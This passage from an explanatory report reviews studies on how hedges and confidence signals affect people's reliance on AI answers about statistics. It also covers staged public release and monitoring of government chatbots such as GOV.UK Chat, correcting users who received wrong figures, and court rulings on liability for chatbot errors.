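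First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% and lowered their agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who had no AI did best, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI was right only about half the time.

The researchers also looked at right and wrong replies separately. They hadn't planned this in advance, so these figures are less certain than the main result.

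**Estimated share of replies that people accepted**

| | Wrong replies | Right replies |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 52.0% | 83.1% |

People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") on some replies accepted fewer wrong replies, even when those replies had no hedge. The hedges may have made them warier of the whole system, and they also said they were less willing to use it (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). Impersonal hedges mainly affected the replies that carried them. They cut acceptance of wrong replies by 15 percentage points, but also cut acceptance of right ones by 12.

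The researchers assigned these hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which replies were wrong. They probably helped by sending people to other sources. Checking usually confirms a right answer and exposes a wrong one, so even a badly placed hedge can improve accuracy if people follow it up. Most people who ask a public chatbot for an unemployment rate won't check it, and a hedge may just lead them to discard a correct figure.

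Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
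| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so the exact values are rough. They also don't predict what people will do with a full reply. Kim and colleagues' participants still accepted about half of the wrong replies that began with "I'm not sure" or a similar phrase. An LLM that chooses its own phrases could easily write "pretty sure" one day and "quite sure" the next for the same level of confidence. A program that chooses from two or three fixed phrases tested by the builder is safer.

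### What people think "85% confident" means

People interpret a confidence percentage in several incompatible ways, even though it looks less ambiguous than a phrase. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for a chatbot that gave its confidence as 85% or 30%. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

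These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again. The "share of the answer" reading doesn't make sense for a single figure, because either 12.9% is the rate the user asked for or it isn't.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person rated one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one of three questions. One was about caring for a snake plant, and the other two turned on a number:

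- A 2 kg block is pushed with a force of 4 newtons, with no friction. The right answer gave an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the wrong one multiplied where it should have divided and gave 8.
- A patient needs a starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The right answer gave 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg.

On a five-point accuracy scale, people gave right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave five times the correct drug dose.

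Some screenshots had no confidence signal. The others had a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Answers with a high-confidence signal scored 3.77 for accuracy, and those with a low-confidence signal scored 3.62. The form of the signal made little difference. People trusted labels slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

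The researchers attached both high and low confidence signals to right and wrong answers alike, so the signals couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A low signal lowered the ratings of right answers about as much as those of wrong ones. The experiment shows that people notice confidence signals and adjust their opinions a little, but it can't show how much a calibrated signal would help.

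After participants learned whether their answer had been right, the differences between the forms disappeared. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. A confident mistake may therefore reduce trust in a tool more than a tentative one, at least among users who discover the mistake.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

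In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three US cities appeared in a photo, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

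| | AI states 60% | AI states 70% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong suggestion | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Didn't switch to a right suggestion | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Improvement over the person's own first choices | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

(The second row looks high because it seems to include photos for which the person had already chosen the AI's answer and had nothing to change.)

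An error of only ten points in the AI's confidence, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and the three groups trusted their AIs about equally. An error this small would be hard to detect after ten practice photos with no feedback.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them which answers were right. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI switched to fewer of its wrong suggestions (32%), but they also passed up more of the right ones (80%). They improved by 8.0 points, hardly more than before. A note warning that a tool tends to be overconfident is therefore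 a poor substitute for correcting its percentages.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

A user's trust in the system also affects whether they accept its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms with a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy. Where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

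Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced overreliance, as did explanations of why the AI might be wrong. But the researchers knew when to use them only because participants rated their trust after every problem. Attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour weren't accurate enough, so this approach would be hard to use in a public tool.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Did low confidence coincide with errors? | Could people check? | Main result |
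|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Yes, by arrangement | Yes, by asking again | Right choices on the hard task doubled |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes, with any source | First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | The researchers didn't calibrate it | Yes, but the questions were hard | No gain in accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Confidence matched accuracy on average in one group | No | Miscalibration reduced the benefit of the AI |
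| Warren and colleagues | No | No, they saw a screenshot | Accuracy ratings moved by 0.15 points |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In the car experiment, right choices doubled while reliability ratings hardly changed, so the colours would have seemed to do almost nothing if the researchers had collected only ratings. Warren and colleagues collected only ratings, as did Li and Aral, who found that highlighting lowered trust slightly. The small effects in these two studies don't rule out large effects on decisions.

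Checking matters because a warning doesn't give people the right answer. The car buyers could get the right answer by asking one more question, but the people looking at city photos had nothing else to consult, so they could only decide how much to believe the AI.

Suppose users normally accept 60% of wrong figures and 95% of right ones, and a red mark lowers these shares to 30% and 80%. In the calibration test of 1,000 answers, the 200 least certain include 56 of the 80 errors. To show the effect of tracking errors well, the table compares marking those 200 with marking 200 at random.

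**What 200 red marks achieve (invented data)**

| | Least certain answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures marked | 56 | 16 |
| Right figures marked | 144 | 184 |
| Fewer people misled | 17 | 5 |
| More people who reject a right figure | 22 | 28 |
| Net value if a mistake costs 2 | +12 | −18 |

The last row gives each avoided mistake a weight of 2 and each lost right answer a weight of 1. Users react to the marks in the same way in both columns, but the first signal helps them and the second harms them. Even with the better signal, most of the marked figures are right, and 24 errors are unmarked.

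### Designing the signal

The builder should first calibrate the confidence signal, because users are unlikely to notice when it is wrong. This means using audited questions to find out how often figures marked as uncertain are right, and how often unmarked ones are. If 90% of marked figures and 92% of unmarked ones are right, the mark only creates doubt and the builder should leave it out.

The signal should also predict the mistakes that matter to users. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code with low token probabilities. For official statistics, the signal should reflect the chance that the system chose the wrong row, year or place. Two independently written queries that select different age groups are a better reason for a warning than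 a digit with a low token probability.

The builder should then mark only the doubtful part of the answer. In "12.9% in 2025 among people aged 16 to 24", the system may have high confidence in the year but low confidence in the age group. A warning on the age group shows the user what to check, whereas a "low confidence" label on the whole answer doesn't. Spatharioti and colleagues found schemes with more than two colours less effective in pilot tests, so a single mark is a sensible starting point.

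A green mark or a "high confidence" label is riskier than a red mark. In the car experiment, red marks alone worked about as well as red and green together, and any error the signal misses would get a green mark.

The screen should also explain the signal in wording that can be read only one way. "About 7 in 10 figures with this warning were right in our tests" is clearer than "72% confident" because readers can see what the number counts. They can't mistake it for a share of the answer or a sign that the answer has already been checked. The wording also keeps the system's confidence separate from the survey's margin of error.

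Next to the warning, the user needs something to do. "Please verify this information" leaves all the work to them. A better choice is to show the likely alternative:

"The rate was 12.9% in 2025 among people aged 16 to 24. We may have chosen the wrong age group. About 7 in 10 figures with this warning were right in our tests. You can also see the rate for everyone aged 16 and over."

The last sentence would be a link that opens the table at the other row. If the system has no alternative, it can give the phone number of someone who can answer the question.

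Finally, the builder should run a user test that measures underreliance as well as overreliance. The test should show people right and wrong figures, each with and without the warning. If the warning appeared only on wrong figures, as in the car experiment, it would look better than it is.

Suppose the builder fears that a warning will raise the share of people who reject a correct figure from 5% to 20%. If each person sees one such figure, the sample-size formula for comparing two versions gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225, or about 73 people per group. Participants should be able to open the table or leave the tool during the test, because the value of a warning depends largely on what people do after they see it.

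## Releasing the tool to the public and correcting its mistakes

A user test covers only the tasks its designers thought of. The public will ask other questions, and the tables behind the answers will change. The team should therefore write down limits for the release, open the tool to a few people first, and keep measuring after the launch.

### Limits written before the launch

The number of people a tool misleads depends on both its error rate and its overreliance rate, so each needs a limit. If the service's owner will tolerate 1,200 people misled per 100,000 answers, the team could limit errors to 3% and overreliance to 40%, because 100,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 1,200.

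The tool passes only if the upper end of its 95% interval, not just the measured rate, is below the limit. A measured error rate of 2% would pass in an audit of 1,200 questions but not in one of 300. An overreliance test in which 30 of 100 people accept a wrong figure would narrowly pass, since its interval ends at 39.6%.

A single limit on the number of people misled, though simpler, would allow the release of a tool with a 1% error rate whose users believe every answer. That tool would mislead 1,000 people per 100,000 answers, and 3,000 if a missed update tripled its error rate. The team also needs limits on how many right answers users reject and how many questions get no figure. Otherwise a tool could pass by making users distrust its answers or by rarely giving a figure.

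Someone other than the developers should approve the limits before any results come in, because a team that has just measured 3.4% will easily find reasons to accept a limit of 3.5%.

The tool should withhold some kinds of figures, however well it does on average. A first list of these might include drug doses, benefit amounts that depend on personal details, and statistics for places where the auditors asked too few questions to estimate an error rate. The list should also include the reply the tool gives instead.

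GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, has a component that could enforce a list of barred topics. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an LLM first classifies the user's message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, then picks from a fixed set of response types. An LLM can misclassify a question, so a team using this method should test several wordings of every barred topic.

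### How GOV.UK Chat reached the public

GOV.UK Chat officially launched almost three years after its first prototype in July 2023. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, which included an exercise where colleagues tried to break the system. A dozen users tried it next, and then the team invited 1,000 more.

Nearly 70% of users in late 2023 found the answers useful. The team still didn't open the tool to everyone, because the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires, as the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains. Two public pilots followed, then a two-step release.

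| Stage | Who could use it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First public pilot, on the web | Recruited users | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions |
| Second public pilot, in the GOV.UK app | People testing an early version of the app | 641 people, 2,670 questions |
| Quiet release, 26 March 2026 | Everyone with the app, but with no publicity | More than 7,800 people and 15,000 questions by mid-May |
| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Everyone with the app | – |

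The quiet release is worth copying because it brought in people with their own questions, but few enough for staff to watch closely. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that performance stayed level with the second pilot. Chat is still available only in the app, although its developers plan to explore a web version.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main results of the pilots. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, helped by a new ability to ask users what they meant, and took an average of 10.7 seconds. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. Even so, at these rates, if all 15,000 questions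 in the quiet release were within scope, about 1,300 would have received an answer below that standard.

In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people responded, so each percentage could be off by about 13 points. In 2023, almost the same share, just under 65%, were satisfied with a version that wasn't accurate enough to release. The users were different, but the comparison suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of whether a tool is ready.

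The published results don't separate figures from other answers or include an overreliance rate. An average of 90% could also hide topics on which Chat does worse. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) describes criticism from the tax expert Dan Neidle, who said Chat had given misleading answers to some tax questions. Tax is one of the subjects people ask Chat about most.

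### A rule for switching a topic off

Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen answers on each topic every week, and the team stops giving figures on any topic with four or more errors. If a topic's true error rate is 2%, the rule will trigger by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, this will happen in about three weeks out of four. A team with ten topics at the 2% rate can expect a false alarm every five or six weeks.

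False alarms are tolerable if people can get help elsewhere. While testing its own chatbot in August 2026, Singapore's government said the tool was no replacement for helplines or officers who speak to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

The team should stop the tool from giving figures on a topic after even one error that could harm someone's health or cause them to lose a benefit. It should restore the figures only after it has found the cause and the tool has passed tests on both the questions it failed and a new random sample.

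When the tool gives a bad answer, switching off the whole topic protects people while the team looks for a general solution. Correcting only that answer can miss other wordings of the question, as seems to have happened when Google removed its liver-test summaries for two searches. GOV.UK Chat's developers rule out fixes aimed at particular questions, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

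### Answers that change overnight

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and eligibility but can't file applications. The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) reports that the government built it with Google and that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services. The government doesn't seem to have published any accuracy results for it.

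Some of the chatbot's answers changed within a day. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the first day, when people asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day, it said it didn't provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. It still used official price data to reject the claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

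It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Official statistics can be politically sensitive too, and users would have the same doubts if an unemployment rate disappeared shortly before an election. The team could help reduce those doubts by publishing a log of every topic it switches off, with the date and reason.

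A team can notice such changes itself by asking the tool the same questions every day, as Full Fact did with chatbots. A program compares each reply with the previous day's and alerts staff if the figure has changed but the source table hasn't, or if a figure has disappeared. The questions should include some on barred topics, in case the tool starts giving figures for them.

Fixed questions detect changes, but they measure the overall error rate poorly because developers gradually tune the tool to them. Replacing some of the questions each month reduces this problem. UK teams could take questions from CitizenQuery-UK, because the Open Data Institute (ODI) plans to refresh that benchmark regularly and release code for continued monitoring.

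### Revised tables and weekly samples

An unchanged tool can also give a wrong figure because the facts have changed. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example from two staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone searches for the cost of setting up a charity, and an AI Overview gives £40 by post or £13 online. The official fees for setting up a company had been £124 by post and £100 online since February 1, 2026, so a person who budgeted for the online price would be £87 short.

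A tool that records the source and edition behind each answer can avoid giving outdated figures. When a publisher revises a table, a program finds every stored answer that used it and withholds those answers until the tool has fetched the new figures. Fees and tax rates often change on a date announced in advance, so the program should store that date too. An alert based only on changes to the page could come weeks too early, when the publisher first announces the new fee.

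People still need to read some of the answers. GOV.UK Chat's developers combine automated tests, expert review of conversations, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for staff. Reviewing flagged answers is the quickest way to find known kinds of error, but only a random sample can provide an error rate, because flagged answers leave out the errors that the software misses.

The records also have to be reliable. A US Treasury inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects unreliable data on its chatbots, which limits its ability to tell whether they work (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). Wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns (Cohn, 2026, *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*).

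### Why complaints miss most errors

People complain about mistakes they notice. Suppose a tool gives 4,000 people a wrong answer, and half of them accept it. Of those 2,000, 100 find out later, perhaps when an office returns their form. With the 2,000 who rejected the answer, that makes 2,100 people who know something was wrong. If 2% of them complain, the team receives 42 complaints about 4,000 errors.

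Now suppose the errors become more plausible, so that users accept 3,000 of them and 150 of those users later discover the mistake. Only 1,150 people then know about a mistake, and the team receives 23 complaints. A manager who watched only complaints would see them fall by almost half and think the tool had improved, even though the number of people misled has risen by half.

Some people who suspect an error may blame themselves. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users believed an answer would be wrong only if they had made a mistake in asking. Others thought they could spot any inaccuracy. Regular use won't necessarily make people better at spotting errors, because they seldom learn which answers were wrong. The number of complaints therefore doesn't measure safety, though each complaint is still worth investigating.

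### Reaching people who got a wrong figure

Correcting the tool doesn't help someone who has already copied 12.9% into a form. If the system saved the cell each answer came from, the team can search its records for everyone who received that figure by mistake, however they worded the question.

Contacting people who received a wrong figure is harder. GOV.UK Chat asks people not to share personal information and filters it out if they do. This protects privacy, but it leaves no address for sending a correction. An app could show a notice the next time the person opens it. A website could offer a "Tell me if this figure changes" button and keep an email address only for people who choose it. Everyone else would depend on a public corrections page.

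The correction should repeat the wrong figure so that people recognise it: "On March 3 we told you that unemployment in Region North was 12.9%. That was the rate for people aged 16 to 24. The rate for everyone aged 16 and over was 5.2%. If you used our figure in a grant application, call this number." The team should start with the errors that could harm people the most and any that involve a deadline.

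### Who answers for a wrong figure

Courts have begun to hold organisations responsible for what their AI tools tell the public. In the most detailed ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers. AI Overviews had linked them to scams and to unrelated companies. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

German courts had treated search engines as intermediaries, which only have to act after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that an Overview is Google's own statement. The Overview summarises pages in new words and a new structure, and in this case it included claims that weren't in any of the linked pages. Google controls the algorithms and could have compared the text with its sources. The court added that people can use the internet without Overviews, so the reasons for protecting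 ordinary search engines didn't apply.

Google's handling of the complaint also counted against it. The publishers complained on February 2, 2026, first to an email address that couldn't process complaints and then through Google's online form. A search on February 10 still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The Overviews later changed, but the court found that the claims could come back, and Google had not made a binding promise to prevent that. A team that corrects an answer without making such a promise may therefore still face a court order.

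The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court. It awards no damages, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The ruling protects businesses from false claims about them. A wrong unemployment rate doesn't defame anyone, so someone who acted on one couldn't use the same argument.

Two other cases concern chatbots on companies' own websites. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline wasn't responsible because its chatbot was a third party. In May 2026, a higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, rejected a similar argument from a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had falsely called its two doctors specialists. A consumer organisation brought that case under the law on unfair competition, and the court ordered the company to stop.

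DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points out that neither decision comes from a high-level court, so neither settles the law elsewhere. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would have much more authority. Vetrugno sees a trend in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), because courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg reached similar conclusions in 2025 under different laws.

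DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

These cases involved companies, and different rules may apply to a public body. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that the supplier will take the blame. The contract should give the buyer access to the answer records, set a deadline for corrections, and settle who pays if a wrong figure causes a loss.

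### What "AI can make mistakes" achieves

Many tools carry a permanent disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", but its legal value is uncertain. In Munich, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I replied that the chance to check a statement doesn't normally free its publisher from liability. It compared Overviews to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher is responsible even if the article itself gives the full story. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still repeated after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify".

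The court also noted that the Overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning would have weakened that point, but the text would still have been Google's own. In California, a defendant might use a warning to argue that the user was partly at fault.

There is little evidence that the line changes what people do. No controlled experiment seems to have tested it on people who then receive a wrong figure. GOV.UK Chat's developers found that some users thought its answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, so they explained the risks before people started, including that the tool could state wrong information confidently. The app version reduces this introduction to three messages, one of which encourages people to double-check answers. Users said they expect accuracy warnings, but that doesn't show that they check more.

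If the line is the same on every answer, users also can't use it to work out which answer to doubt. Randomly placed hedges did help people in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, but probably only because the hedges led them to check other sources.

A team could test the line by showing it to half the participants in a user test. The effect may well be small, and detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 people per group. Without such a test, the team should assume the line has no effect and meet its overreliance limit by other means.
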